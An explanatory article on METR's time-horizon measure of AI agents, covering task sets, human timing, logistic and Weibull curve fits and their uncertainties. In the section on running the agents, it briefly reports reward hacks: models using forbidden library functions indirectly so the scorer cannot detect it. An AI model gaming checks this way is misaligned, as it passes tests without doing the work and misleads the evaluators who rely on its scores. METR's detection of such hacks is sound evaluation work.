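# How AI agents' success rates change as tasks get longer

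## What does it mean for success to change with task length?

An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly issues a command or calls a tool, reads the result and chooses its next action, until it finishes the task or runs out of budget. Researchers test agents on tasks that range from questions a programmer answers in three seconds to software projects that take a skilled person 30 hours. Any one agent tends to succeed less often on the longer tasks, but each new generation of agents finishes tasks that the previous one could not. Good evidence supports both observations, and they are compatible because they concern different quantities.

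A typical task comes from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* by Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), a study by the research organisation METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research). The agent must write a Python program that converts data files from one format to another, inferring the conversion rules from example files. A skilled person needs about 56 minutes. An agent might open the examples, draft a program, run it, see that the dates came out wrong, correct the program and submit it.

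The model only produces text. The software around it, called the scaffold, passes the model's commands to a computer, returns the output, manages the model's memory of earlier steps and starts the next turn of the loop. The testers also limit how much text the agent may process in one attempt. This limit is called the token budget and is counted in word fragments called tokens. When the agent submits its program, an automatic check marks it pass or fail.

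A model's output varies from run to run, so an agent can pass a task once and fail it the next time. Testers therefore repeat each task. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, calls each attempt a trial. METR makes six independent attempts per task, according to its regularly updated page of measurements, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. An agent that passes three of the six has a 50% success rate on that task. Averaging these rates over many tasks of similar length gives the agent's success rate at that length.

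On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, METR's GPT-5 agent passed every attempt on about a third, failed every attempt on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A 50% success rate at two hours therefore depends mostly on which two-hour tasks the agent can do, and only partly on luck in each attempt.

### What "length" can mean

Task length is usually measured by how long a skilled person with little prior context takes to do the task. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, times them, and averages the successful attempts. Prior context makes a big difference. When Kwa and colleagues timed people on fixes to METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the people who maintained it, and the agents' results fitted the contractors' times better. A "two-hour task" is one that takes a new hire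 two hours. If the same ratio held, someone who knew the code would need between 7 and 24 minutes.

Human time is also a rough guide to how difficult a task is for a model. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 26 models on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. It rises much more between 30 minutes and five hours than between 3 and 30 minutes, although both are tenfold increases. Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026), in *Beyond Resolution Rates*, found twelve small bug-fixing tasks that none of 19 coding agents solved, though human annotators had estimated that four of them would take under 15 minutes and the rest under an hour.

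One could instead count the steps a task requires, meaning the operations that even a competent solver cannot avoid. This is closer to what most people mean by a long task, but the steps are hard to count for real work because there are many ways to write a working program. Researchers therefore use proxies, such as the number of separate places in the code that a reference solution changes. Wang, Pneg and Wang (2026) use that count in *Adaptive Consistency Graph for Long-Horizon Agents*, but caution that it describes how a task is made up, not the shortest way to complete it.

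Human completion time and required steps are properties of the task, while the number of actions an agent takes is a property of the attempt and can differ greatly from the number required. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen et al., 2026) calls these the required horizon of a task and the realized horizon of a run, and notes that a task requiring twenty operations can take eighty if the agent fails repeatedly. In one example, an agent in a simulated company had to get the location of some code from a colleague, copy the code and start a server. It messaged the wrong person and spent its last 81 turns reporting that it was still waiting for a reply, so the attempt's total of 98 actions doesn't show how long the task was.

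Action counts also depend on the scaffold. *Agent trajectories as programs* (2026) compares two code-repair scaffolds that average 13 and 33 steps. Even in the same scaffold, two agents can take nearly the same number of actions and get opposite results. Mehtiyev and Assunção describe two such agents attempting a one-line fix to the web framework Django. The agent running Claude 4 Sonnet took 37 actions, made a single edit and solved the task. The agent running the older GPT-4 took 36 actions, produced 28 syntax errors and failed.

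Token counts measure how much text the model processed, which drives the cost of an attempt, but they are a poor measure of how much useful work it did. In tests of code repair by Wang, Pneg and Wang, one elaborate planning method used a median of 1.075 million tokens per attempt and solved 22.3% of the tasks, while a plain agent loop used 0.128 million and solved 60.3%. Clock time is even harder to interpret because it varies with the company that runs the model and with the exact setup, so METR does not report it.

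People still confuse clock time with human completion time, largely because of a measure called the time horizon. An agent's 50% time horizon is the human completion time at which its predicted success rate is 50%, based on a curve fitted to its results. A two-hour horizon means that the agent has about a 50% chance of completing tasks that would take a person two hours, not that it works for two hours. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they write code faster and take fewer actions. They take fewer actions because they often write a program in one go and have less to look up.

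METR (2026) describes the horizon as the amount of serial human labour that an AI can replace with a 50% success rate. It warns against delegating every task shorter than the horizon, because some work is worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more.

The word "serial" means that adding work that could be done in parallel does not make a task longer. By METR's rule, 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, not as a 1,000-hour task, because 1,000 people or copies of an agent could divide them up. Searching a ten-million-word text for a few facts is not a long task either, for the same reason. METR has in mind something more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts.

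### Three relations

An agent's success rate falls as tasks get longer, even when the model, scaffold and budget stay the same. Kwa and colleagues averaged success rates over all the models they tested and found that the average fell nearly linearly with the logarithm of task length, measured as human completion time. Each doubling of task length therefore lowered the average success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points.

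A different experiment keeps the task fixed and changes the budget. It measures progress on that task, either as the chance of finishing it or as the share of its steps completed. An agent with a larger budget can still stop early, so extra budget should normally help or make no difference. How much it helps has to be measured and may vary by task.

The trend that makes headlines plots the length of task that the best models can manage against their release dates. Kwa and colleagues put the 50% horizon at two seconds for GPT-2, from 2019, and 110 minutes for o3, from 2025, with a doubling about every seven months. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about twelve for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, though the 95% confidence interval for the second figure runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant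 model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reported that public models' abilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

Some invented success rates show how the first relation can fall while the other two rise:

| | 15-minute task | 2-hour task | 16-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 85% | 50% | 15% |
| Newer model, same budget | 95% | 80% | 50% |
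| Newer model, four times the budget | 96% | 85% | 60% |

In every row, success falls as tasks get longer. On the 16-hour task, the larger budget raises the newer model's success rate from 50% to 60%. At the same budget, the 50% horizon, which is the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, rises from two hours for the older model to 16 hours for the newer one. The horizon can grow like this without success falling any less steeply as tasks get longer.

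The real figures follow the same pattern. Kwa and colleagues found that the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time is four to six times shorter than the length at which it succeeds half the time. For o3, which succeeded half the time on 110-minute tasks, that ratio implies 80% success only on tasks of roughly 18 to 28 minutes. o3 was therefore far from dependable on 110-minute tasks, and its failures on longer ones were not evidence that progress had stopped.

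The relations are not fully independent in practice, because every measurement of success against length uses a particular budget. If that budget is too small for the long tasks, success falls with length just because the agent runs out. METR therefore checks after each evaluation whether the model had enough tokens. Anthropic also found that changing only the machine resources available to an agent could shift scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a coding test, by 6 percentage points. It concluded that agents with different resource budgets and time limits are not taking the same test.

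### Why the agent's own action count misleads

Timing people is slow and expensive. It is easier to sort attempts by the number of actions the agent took, which its logs already record, and see how the success rate changes. Wang, Peng and Wang do this for BrowseComp-Plus, a set of 830 questions that an agent must answer by searching a fixed collection of documents, with a nominal limit of 100 actions per question. Using the model DeepSeek-v4-flash and their own method of organising an agent's memory, they report 88.7% success among attempts that ended within 20 actions and 6.9% among those that took 61 to 100. The plain agent loop shows a similar drop, from 279 successes in 287 attempts (97.2%) to 24 in 170 (14.1%).

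The steep drop in success in these numbers may not be due entirely to task length, because the action count is partly a consequence of failing. An agent that finds the answer stops, while one that doesn't may keep searching, so failures collect among the high counts whatever the length of the task. Imagine 100 questions that each require exactly ten steps. On 80 of them, the agent finds the answer in ten actions and stops. On the other 20, it makes a mistake and takes 60 actions or more, finding the answer on only two. When the questions are grouped by action count, success drops from 100% to 10%, even though they all require the same number of steps.

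Wang et al. also warn that observed length "reflects both task difficulty and agent behavior", and that the figures do not establish that changing the action limit would improve success. The short and long groups also contain different questions, so the drop does not show what would happen to any one question if the agent worked on it for longer.

The two influences can be hard to separate in coding agents. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (Majgaonkar et al., 2025) found that failed attempts were 12.6% to 82.5% longer than successful ones, depending on the scaffold and the test set. Some of the extra length does look like wandering. *Agent trajectories as programs* reports long streaks of consecutive edits in SWE-agent's failed attempts at tasks that a simpler scaffold solved.

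Mehtiyev and Assunção reproduced the pattern in all 19 of their agents, whose failed attempts were between 14% and 112% longer than their successful ones. But when they compared attempts at the same tasks, using the 416 that some agents solved and others did not, successful attempts were longer, averaging 44.0 steps against 39.6 for failed ones. Wandering therefore cannot fully explain the pattern. Agents both take more steps and fail more often on harder tasks, and a comparison that pools all tasks mixes the two effects.

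The comparison within tasks also has a weakness, because it compares different agents. The stronger agents may simply be more thorough, and agents that spent more of their steps on testing tended to solve more tasks. Neither comparison isolates the effect of a longer task. That requires a measure of length that is fixed before the attempt begins. Human completion time is an imperfect measure, but nothing an agent does during an attempt can change it.

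## How is a time horizon measured?

METR measures an agent's time horizon using tasks of very different lengths, a human completion time for each task, and the agent's record of passes and failures. It fits a curve to that record and finds the task length at which the curve crosses a 50% success rate. Kwa and colleagues introduced the method in March 2025, and METR has since changed only the tasks, the testing software and one detail of the curve fitting.

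### Choosing the tasks

A task consists of written instructions, a program that scores the result, and usually some starting material such as code or data. Automatic scoring makes it practical to run each agent hundreds of times, but it excludes work that only a person can judge. Kwa and colleagues used 170 tasks from three collections.

The largest source of tasks was HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks), which supplied 97 in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning. These tasks take people between one minute and 30 hours. They were designed to be realistic work that someone with a few years' experience could do, not to be as hard as possible. RE-Bench added seven machine learning research problems, each with a fixed length of eight hours. In one, the agent receives a small language model with part of it scrambled and must restore as much of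 the model's performance as it can.

These two collections are too hard for early models. GPT-3 failed every HCAST and RE-Bench task, which shows only that its horizon is below a minute. Kwa and colleagues therefore wrote 66 single-step questions that take between one and 30 seconds, called Software Atomic Actions (SWAA). GPT-3 answered 65% of them correctly. To avoid favouring any model, the researchers wrote the questions before running a model on them, and then dropped five that more than one person had got wrong.

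Five of the 170 tasks give an idea of the range:

| Human time | Task |
|---|---|
| 3 seconds | Pick out the shell script from four file names |
| 1 minute | Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia |
| 9 minutes | Find and fix an error in the input files of a molecular simulation |
| 56 minutes | Write a program that converts data files, inferring the rules from examples |
| 8 hours | Rewrite parts of a tool for testing trades so that it runs 30 times faster on a graphics processor |

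Some scoring programs return a score between 0 and 1 instead of a pass or a fail. For HCAST, Kwa and colleagues counted a score as a pass if it reached the target that people had also been given. For RE-Bench, the agent had to match the average score of people who had worked for seven to nine hours. When they gave partial credit instead, the horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet rose from about one hour to nearly two. They considered the higher figure an overstatement, because averaging a score of 0.5 is easier than matching a person half the time.

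In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* replaced the original set with a revised set of 228 tasks. METR added 73 HCAST tasks. It also removed 15 tasks and revised 53, mostly because their descriptions were confusing, their scoring was faulty or they were easy to cheat on. The number of tasks lasting eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR also moved its tests from its own software, Vivaria, to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute.

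The estimated horizons also changed. GPT-5's 50% horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while that of a 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. METR attributes these changes mainly to the new tasks and chance, and less to the new software. Horizons measured on the old and new task sets are therefore not directly comparable, even for the same model.

METR changed the tasks again in November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added tasks estimated to take humans far longer than those in the original set, as well as tasks that are more open-ended. In one, the agent designs a new test for AI models and METR's researchers score the design.

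### Timing people

Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 timed attempts by people, totalling 2,529 hours. Outside contractors did the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks. They had about five years of relevant experience on average, and most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. On HCAST, they worked in the same computer environment as the agents, and METR recorded their screens and audio to prevent cheating. They earned bonuses for succeeding and for finishing faster than other contractors.

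The contractors had the right skills but didn't know the project, which helps explain why they were much slower than the maintainers of METR's own code. A maintainer remembers the software's past bugs, knows where to look in the code, and can tell whether the organisation would want a quick patch or a thorough repair.

METR designs its tasks to need little background knowledge, but people still need time to get oriented. Kwa and colleagues watched 50 recordings and found that people spent over a quarter of their time reminding themselves of relevant information, such as how to use a particular networking command. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, reading the instructions and working out how to submit an answer often took between 25% and 75% of the total time, so a ten-minute task may involve only a few minutes of problem-solving.

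The usual timing setup adds seconds or tens of seconds to every attempt, which is too much error for a question that takes two seconds to answer. METR's staff therefore answered the SWAA questions in a web application that stopped the timer as soon as they chose an answer. RE-Bench needed no timing because everyone had eight hours to get the best score they could.

When several people complete a task, METR takes the geometric mean of their times, which is the *n*th root of the product of all *n* times. If one person takes 30 minutes and another takes two hours, the geometric mean is 60 minutes, while the ordinary average is 75. The geometric mean gives less weight to the occasional very slow attempt, and Kwa and colleagues found that it predicted the agents' success better. METR estimates that using ordinary averages would make the human times about 25% longer.

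Failed attempts don't count towards a task's length. People succeeded in 236 of 249 attempts at the SWAA questions, but in only 286 of 558 attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks. Kwa and colleagues left the failures out because many had little to do with the task. Some people lacked the necessary expertise, and others gave up for unclear reasons, perhaps boredom or interruptions. The pay scheme also made it worthwhile to guess early and move on to an easier task.

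Leaving failures out tends to make hard tasks look shorter than they are, because each task's length then comes only from the people who finished it. Counting the failures would raise the models' horizons by 28% to 47%, according to *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026). But treating every failure as a lack of ability is also a problem. Kwa and colleagues applied their method for agents to the contractors and got a 50% horizon of about 1.5 hours, even though METR paid the contractors to work for up to eight hours on a task. They considered this figure artificially low because of the pay scheme.

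Some tasks have no usable human time because nobody attempted them under test conditions or nobody succeeded. Researchers estimate the length of these tasks, partly from similar tasks and from informal trial runs that check whether a task works. They did this for 21 of the original HCAST tasks. In Time Horizon 1.1, METR has measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more.

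### Running the agents

METR first tries a new model on a small set of practice tasks that don't count towards the result. It uses them to choose a scaffold and fix failures unrelated to the model's ability. Kwa and colleagues ran most models in a simple scaffold that carried out one command at a time. The model o1 seemed to struggle with tools, so they gave it a scaffold that made it propose six actions at each turn, rate them and carry out the best one. A published horizon therefore describes a model in a particular scaffold, and a better scaffold might have produced a longer one.

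The agent then attempts every task in the main set. Kwa and colleagues ran each task eight times. METR now runs each one six times, which makes roughly a thousand attempts. These could in theory finish within a day, but an evaluation takes at least one to two weeks because the testing software or the tasks sometimes break and people have to check the results.

One of METR's checks is for what it calls reward hacks, in which an agent passes without doing what the task requires. For example, one RE-Bench task forbids certain functions from a programming library, but Kwa and colleagues found that models sometimes used them indirectly, in a way the scoring program could not detect. METR looks for suspicious attempts using language models, keyword searches and manual checks. Several human reviewers then examine the flagged attempts and decide whether to change their scores.

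The other check is whether the agent had enough tokens, because running out on the long tasks would make the horizon look too short.

### Fitting the curve

METR now has a human time and a success rate for every task. Kwa and colleagues relate the two with a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from near 100% on very short tasks to near zero on very long ones:

P = σ(β × (ln h − ln t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

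- **P** is the predicted probability that the agent passes the task.
- **t** is the task's human completion time.
- **h** is the agent's 50% time horizon, in the same units as t.
- **β** is the slope, which sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.
- **ln** is the natural logarithm.
- **σ** is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1.

If a task is exactly as long as the horizon, ln h − ln t is zero and P is σ(0), or 50%. A shorter task makes the difference positive and raises P above 50%, while a longer task does the opposite. Because the formula uses logarithms, only the ratio between t and h matters, so going from two minutes to four changes the difference by the same amount as going from two hours to four. This suits a set of tasks that runs from one second to 30 hours, a range of about 100,000 to one.

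The human times are already known, so only h and β have to be estimated for each agent. The estimates are the pair of values that makes the observed passes and failures most probable, a method called maximum likelihood. Some tasks are similar, such as making a three-by-three crossword and a five-by-five one, and an agent that can do one can often do the other. Each task in a family of n similar tasks gets a weight of 1/√n, so that large families don't dominate the fit. A family of 16 tasks then counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

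The method resembles item response theory, which exam designers use to estimate question difficulty and candidate ability together from the candidates' answers. Kwa and colleagues instead measure a task's difficulty directly by how long it takes humans. An agent's horizon therefore doesn't depend on which other agents METR has tested, and it is expressed in minutes or hours instead of an abstract score. The drawback is that the formula treats all tasks with the same human time as equally hard for the agent, although some are harder than others.

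### A worked example

Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 60 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. The formula can be rewritten as P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β). Setting t to 15, h to 60 and P to 0.8 gives (1/4)^β = 1/4, so β is 1. With t in minutes, the curve becomes:

P = 1 / (1 + t/60)

| Human time | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 92% |
| 15 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 50% |
| 4 hours | 20% |
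| 8 hours | 11% |

The pattern is easier to see in odds, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. On this curve the odds are 60/t, with t in minutes, so they halve every time the task doubles in length. They are four to one at 15 minutes, one to one at one hour and one to four at four hours. An agent with a one-hour horizon therefore still fails a fifth of the time on 15-minute tasks and succeeds a fifth of the time on four-hour tasks.

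A fourfold gap between the two horizons is at the low end of the four-to-sixfold range that Kwa and colleagues found. If the 80% horizon were 10 minutes instead of 15, β would be about 0.77, and the shallower curve would predict about 25% success at four hours.

The formula can be turned around to find the horizon for any success rate p, as METR (2026) does:

horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

These horizons all come from the same two numbers, so they are not separate measurements. If the agent in the example improved on four-hour tasks and stayed the same on everything else, the fitted curve might become shallower, which would lower the 80% horizon even though the agent had become no worse at short tasks. METR acknowledges this problem and would prefer a more flexible curve, but says there are too few tasks to support more than a couple of extra parameters.

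A steep logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few careless failures there can make the fitted curve shallower and lengthen the 50% horizon. METR tested this by altering the results of Claude Opus 4.6 so that it passed every task under 15 minutes. Although this change only improved the results, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon nearly doubled to more than two hours. Horizons near the length of the longest tasks are especially sensitive, because there are no tasks longer than 30 hours to constrain the far end of the curve. METR has also tried other curve shapes, most of which give recent models shorter 50% horizons.

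A few tasks can also have a large effect on the estimated horizon. *How to game the METR plot* criticises the original set for having only 14 tasks between one and four hours long. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed almost 60% of attempts at tasks of one to two hours, but its estimated 50% horizon was 59 minutes. It had failed all the tasks between two and four hours, and fitting a smooth curve to those failures pulled the curve below the model's actual results on shorter tasks.

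To show how uncertain a horizon is, METR recalculates it many times on random resamples of the data. Each resample draws first from the families of tasks, then from the tasks within them, and then from the individual attempts, allowing repeats at each stage. The confidence interval is the range that contains the middle 95% of the recalculated horizons. For Claude Opus 4.5, METR gives a horizon of 320 minutes, with an interval of 170 to 729 minutes. The interval accounts for chance variation in which tasks and attempts are in the data, but not for errors in the human times or the possibility that the logistic curve has the wrong shape.

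### Why 50%?

A success rate of 50% is too low for most practical uses, but the horizon at that rate is the easiest to measure precisely. The curve is steepest there when plotted against the logarithm of task length, so a small error in the success rate changes the horizon little. In the worked example, the predicted success rate is 50% at 60 minutes and 49% at about 62 minutes, so an error of one percentage point moves the horizon by only 4%. The curve is almost flat near the top, where predicted success is 99% at 36 seconds and 98% at 73 seconds, so the same error doubles the horizon.

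Measuring a 99% horizon would also require far more tasks. METR estimates that it would need about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task lengths, more than its entire set of 228. With fewer, the test could easily miss the rare kind of task that the agent fails. Most of these tasks would have to be very short, and METR notes that short tasks are harder to design and that it is harder to measure reliably how long people take on them.

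Measuring a 99% horizon would also require tasks with almost no faults. If 2% of the tasks were impossible or wrongly scored, even a perfect agent would pass only 98%, and its 99% horizon would come out as zero. The same faults would hardly affect the 50% horizon. METR also publishes 80% horizons, but not 99% horizons. The formula in the worked example gives a 99% horizon of 36 seconds, but that number comes from the assumed shape of the curve, not from observed reliability.

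### The correction of March 2026

On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curves. The fit was supposed to find the values of h and β that best explained the results, but it also included a penalty that grew with the square of β. Such penalties, known as regularisation, can stop a model from following noise too closely. Here there was no good reason to favour small values of β, and METR found that the penalty had made every curve slightly too shallow.

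The effect on the 50% horizon depended on how capable the agent was. A strong agent passes most of the tasks, so the data mainly determine the part of the curve where success is high. If the curve falls too slowly from there as tasks get longer, the horizon comes out too long. A weak agent fails most of the tasks, so the data mainly determine the part where success is low. If the curve rises too slowly from there as tasks get shorter, the horizon comes out too short. The 80% horizons were too short for agents of all abilities.

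Removing the penalty lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. Earlier models' 50% horizons changed less, but their 80% horizons changed more. A 20% reduction would lower a published horizon of 60 minutes to 48 minutes.

A 20% change is small compared with the existing uncertainty, since the confidence intervals often extend from half to double the estimate. The choice of tasks can also change an estimate by more than the mistake did. When METR left out the roughly 15% of its tasks that are public, most models' 50% horizons changed by no more than 10%, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all the drop came from a handful of RE-Bench tasks on which Opus 4.6 had done exceptionally well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on any of the public tasks, and METR judged the high scores to be legitimate.

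## How steeply does one model's success fall as tasks lengthen?

Researchers have used several curves, including METR's logistic curve, to describe how an agent's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The curves predict nearly the same success rates near the 50% horizon but different ones for very short and very long tasks. They also suggest different explanations of how agents fail, although success rates alone are weak evidence for any of them.

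### Independent steps

The simplest account treats a task as a chain of steps. Suppose an agent gets each step right with the same probability p, its chance at one step doesn't depend on how the others went, and a single error ruins the whole task. Its chance of completing n steps is then:

P = pⁿ

An agent that gets 99% of its steps right completes ten steps 90% of the time, 69 steps half the time and 200 steps 13% of the time. An agent that gets 99.9% right completes about 693 steps half the time.

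Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula around to find the number of steps at which success falls to a chosen rate s:

n = ln s / ln p

When errors are rare, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time is almost inversely proportional to its error rate per step. Cutting errors from 1% of steps to 0.5% doubles that length from 69 steps to 138. On a test of single steps, the same improvement would raise the score by only half a percentage point. Sinha and colleagues therefore argue that scores on short tasks can make progress look slower than it is.

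The formula assumes that errors are equally likely at every step and that any error makes the task fail. Neither assumption holds exactly. When Sinha and colleagues had models keep a running total over many turns, accuracy on individual turns fell as the task went on. Agents can also correct their errors, for example by repairing a program after it crashes. The formula is therefore most useful as a baseline that shows how quickly success would fall if both assumptions held.

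### A constant failure rate

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, measured task length in minutes of human work because nobody knows how many steps most real tasks contain. He proposed that an agent that has made no fatal error so far has the same chance of making one in the next minute of that work, however far into the task it is.

Statisticians call the failure rate per unit of length the hazard rate. If it is constant, success decays exponentially:

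S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

Here S(t) is the chance of completing a task with human time t, and h is the agent's 50% horizon. The formula is the same as the one for radioactive decay, with the horizon as the half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent that completes half of its one-hour tasks completes a quarter of its two-hour tasks and about 6% of its four-hour tasks.

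The same formula gives the horizons at other success rates. The 80% horizon is ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or 0.322, times the 50% horizon. The 90% horizon is about a seventh of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth. An agent with a 50% horizon of two hours would succeed at least 80% of the time on tasks of up to about 39 minutes, but at least 99% of the time only on tasks of less than two minutes.

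Ord had several reasons for starting from this model. A constant failure rate follows naturally if a task consists of many parts and the agent must get all of them right. The prediction also doesn't depend on how one divides the task, so an hour of work has the same predicted success rate whether it is treated as one piece, six ten-minute pieces, or one 20-minute piece and forty one-minute pieces. The curve has only one number to estimate, while the logistic curve has two. When Ord drew it over METR's results for six agents, it fitted some of them better than the logistic curve and others worse.

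Ord's model also explains why an agent with a time horizon of one day can't do two days' work just by working for two days. If the agent has a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work and a 50% chance of getting through Tuesday's, it has only a 25% chance of getting through both.

Ord claimed only that a constant rate of failure was roughly true of METR's tasks. He had compared the curves by eye and called for a formal statistical test. He also noticed that the people METR timed did not fit this pattern. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, so a constant rate would put them at about 6% on 12-hour tasks, but they succeeded more than 20% of the time. Perhaps people are better than agents at repairing earlier mistakes. But METR's figures also combined people of different abilities, and Ord pointed out that this alone would make the curve fall more slowly.

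The agents did not seem to fit a constant failure rate exactly either. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon was 15 minutes, about a quarter of its 59-minute 50% horizon. A constant rate predicts about a third, which Ord considered close enough given the noise in the data. But the 50% horizon is usually four to six times the 80% horizon, so the agents' success falls more gradually than a constant rate implies.

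### A failure rate that falls with length

In January 2026, Gus Hamilton refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, the next simplest model that statisticians use for survival times:

S(t) = exp(−(λt)^κ)

- **λ** (lambda) sets the overall failure rate. Halving λ doubles the horizon at every success rate.
- **κ** (kappa) sets how the failure rate changes with length. If κ is 1, the rate is constant and the curve is the same as Ord's. If κ is below 1, the rate falls as tasks get longer. If κ is above 1, it rises, as it does for an ageing machine.

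With a κ of 0.7, for example, the failure rate drops by about 19% each time the length doubles. The rate four hours into a task is then 44% of the rate at 15 minutes. A κ of 0.7 also puts the 80% horizon at about a fifth of the 50% horizon, in the middle of the range that Kwa and colleagues measured.

Hamilton's estimates of κ were below 1 for every model. They clustered around 0.6, according to Ord's February 2026 post, *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. Zhao's *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) gives Hamilton's range for the most advanced models as 0.6 to 0.9. Newer models had a lower λ but about the same κ, so their curves had moved towards longer tasks without changing shape.

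For people, κ was about 0.37. For the same horizon, a lower κ means a higher success rate on tasks longer than the horizon but a lower one on shorter tasks. For example, if a person and an agent with a κ of 0.6 both had a one-hour horizon, the person would succeed on 22% of eight-hour tasks and the agent on 9%. On tasks of seven or eight minutes, the person would succeed 73% of the time and the agent 82%.

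These results changed Ord's mind, and he now thought that agents' failure rates "systematically decline as the task goes on". He was convinced because κ was significantly below 1 for every model. The better fit did not impress him much, since a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well as one without it.

Ord was still puzzled by Claude Opus 4.5, which had a very long 50% horizon but an ordinary 80% horizon. A low, human-like κ would produce this pattern, and Ord had expected the new data to show one. Instead, the fit gave the model a κ like other agents' and a λ like humans'. He suspected that the data on any individual model were too noisy to explain such details.

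### The curves compared

The following table gives the predicted success rates of an agent with a one-hour 50% horizon. The logistic curve is the one from the worked example in the previous section, with a slope of 1.

| Human time | Logistic | Constant rate | Weibull, κ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 92% | 94% | 89% |
| 15 minutes | 80% | 84% | 77% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 20% | 6% | 16% |
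| 8 hours | 11% | 0.4% | 5% |

For 15-minute tasks, the three curves differ by at most seven percentage points, which is hard to detect with a few dozen tasks of similar length. For four-hour tasks, the constant-rate curve is far below the other two. The logistic and Weibull curves remain close until tasks are many times longer than the horizon, where METR has little data for the best models it has tested.

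To compare several curves, METR left out one family of similar tasks, fitted each curve to each model's results on the remaining tasks, and predicted the model's success on the family it had left out. The Weibull curve and a flexible method that assumes no overall formula both predicted success about as well as the logistic curve.

A logistic curve with a single slope for all models gave the best predictions. Nguyen and Fithian later obtained nearly the same result when they reanalyzed METR's data, with the shared slope doing better on 11 of 12 measures. Success may still fall more steeply for some models than for others, but the differences are too small, or METR's data too noisy, for separate slopes to improve the predictions. Two models' fitted slopes are therefore not enough evidence that one model's success falls more gently than the other's.

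The choice of curve matters most for high reliability. In the example, the 99% horizon is 52 seconds with a constant rate, 36 seconds with the logistic curve and about 9 seconds with the Weibull curve. The gap can be wider with curves fitted to real results. Ord reports a Weibull 99% horizon one-twentieth as long as the logistic one. He slightly prefers the Weibull curve because he finds it more plausible before seeing the data, although the logistic curve fits slightly better. He regards 99% horizons as deeply uncertain.

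Errors in the human times affect all these curves. METR estimates that 80% of individual timed attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of researchers' estimates fall within a factor of four. If a task recorded as two hours really takes 40 minutes, an agent's success on it makes two-hour tasks look easier than they are. A task that takes longer than its recorded time makes short tasks look harder. These errors flatten the curve, so success probably falls more steeply with true length than the published fits indicate.

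METR tried to estimate this effect by adding more noise to the human times, seeing how the horizons changed, and extrapolating back to no noise. It concluded that correcting the errors might raise 80% horizons by about 20%, though it could not rule out anything from no change to a 50% increase. The best models' 50% horizons might fall by about 30%, with similarly wide uncertainty.

### Recovery or a mixture of tasks?

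METR records only whether each attempt passed at the end, and it compares different tasks of different lengths. It does not track the risk of failure during any one task, so a κ below 1 does not establish that an agent is less likely to fail in its second hour than in its first. The risk could fall in this way, because an agent that has survived the first hour may have understood the problem, built something that works and learned to fix its mistakes.

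A mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve without any recovery. Suppose half the tasks of every length are easy for the agent and half are hard. Its failure rate is constant within each group, with a half-life of four hours on the easy tasks and 15 minutes on the hard ones.

| Human time | Success on easy tasks | Success on hard tasks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 96% | 50% | 73% |
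| 1 hour | 84% | 6% | 45% |
| 4 hours | 50% | 0% | 25% |

If the average followed a constant failure rate, a 45% success rate at one hour would imply about 4% at four hours. The average is instead 25%, because nearly all the successes at that length are on easy tasks. Someone who saw only the average would conclude that the failure rate falls with length, although it never falls within a task.

Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote to his 2025 paper. Zhao shows that any logistic curve whose 80% horizon is at most a quarter of its 50% horizon could come from a mixture of tasks with constant failure rates, as could any Weibull curve with a κ of 1 or less. In one simulation, Zhao gave every task a constant failure rate, varied the difficulty between tasks, and obtained a fitted κ of 0.53.

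The mixture could even hide a failure rate that rises during each task. In Zhao's model, where tasks differ by a multiplier on their failure rate, a fitted κ of 0.6 shows only that κ within each task is at least 0.6, so it could be 0.6, 1 or 2. Attempting more tasks once each would not narrow the range.

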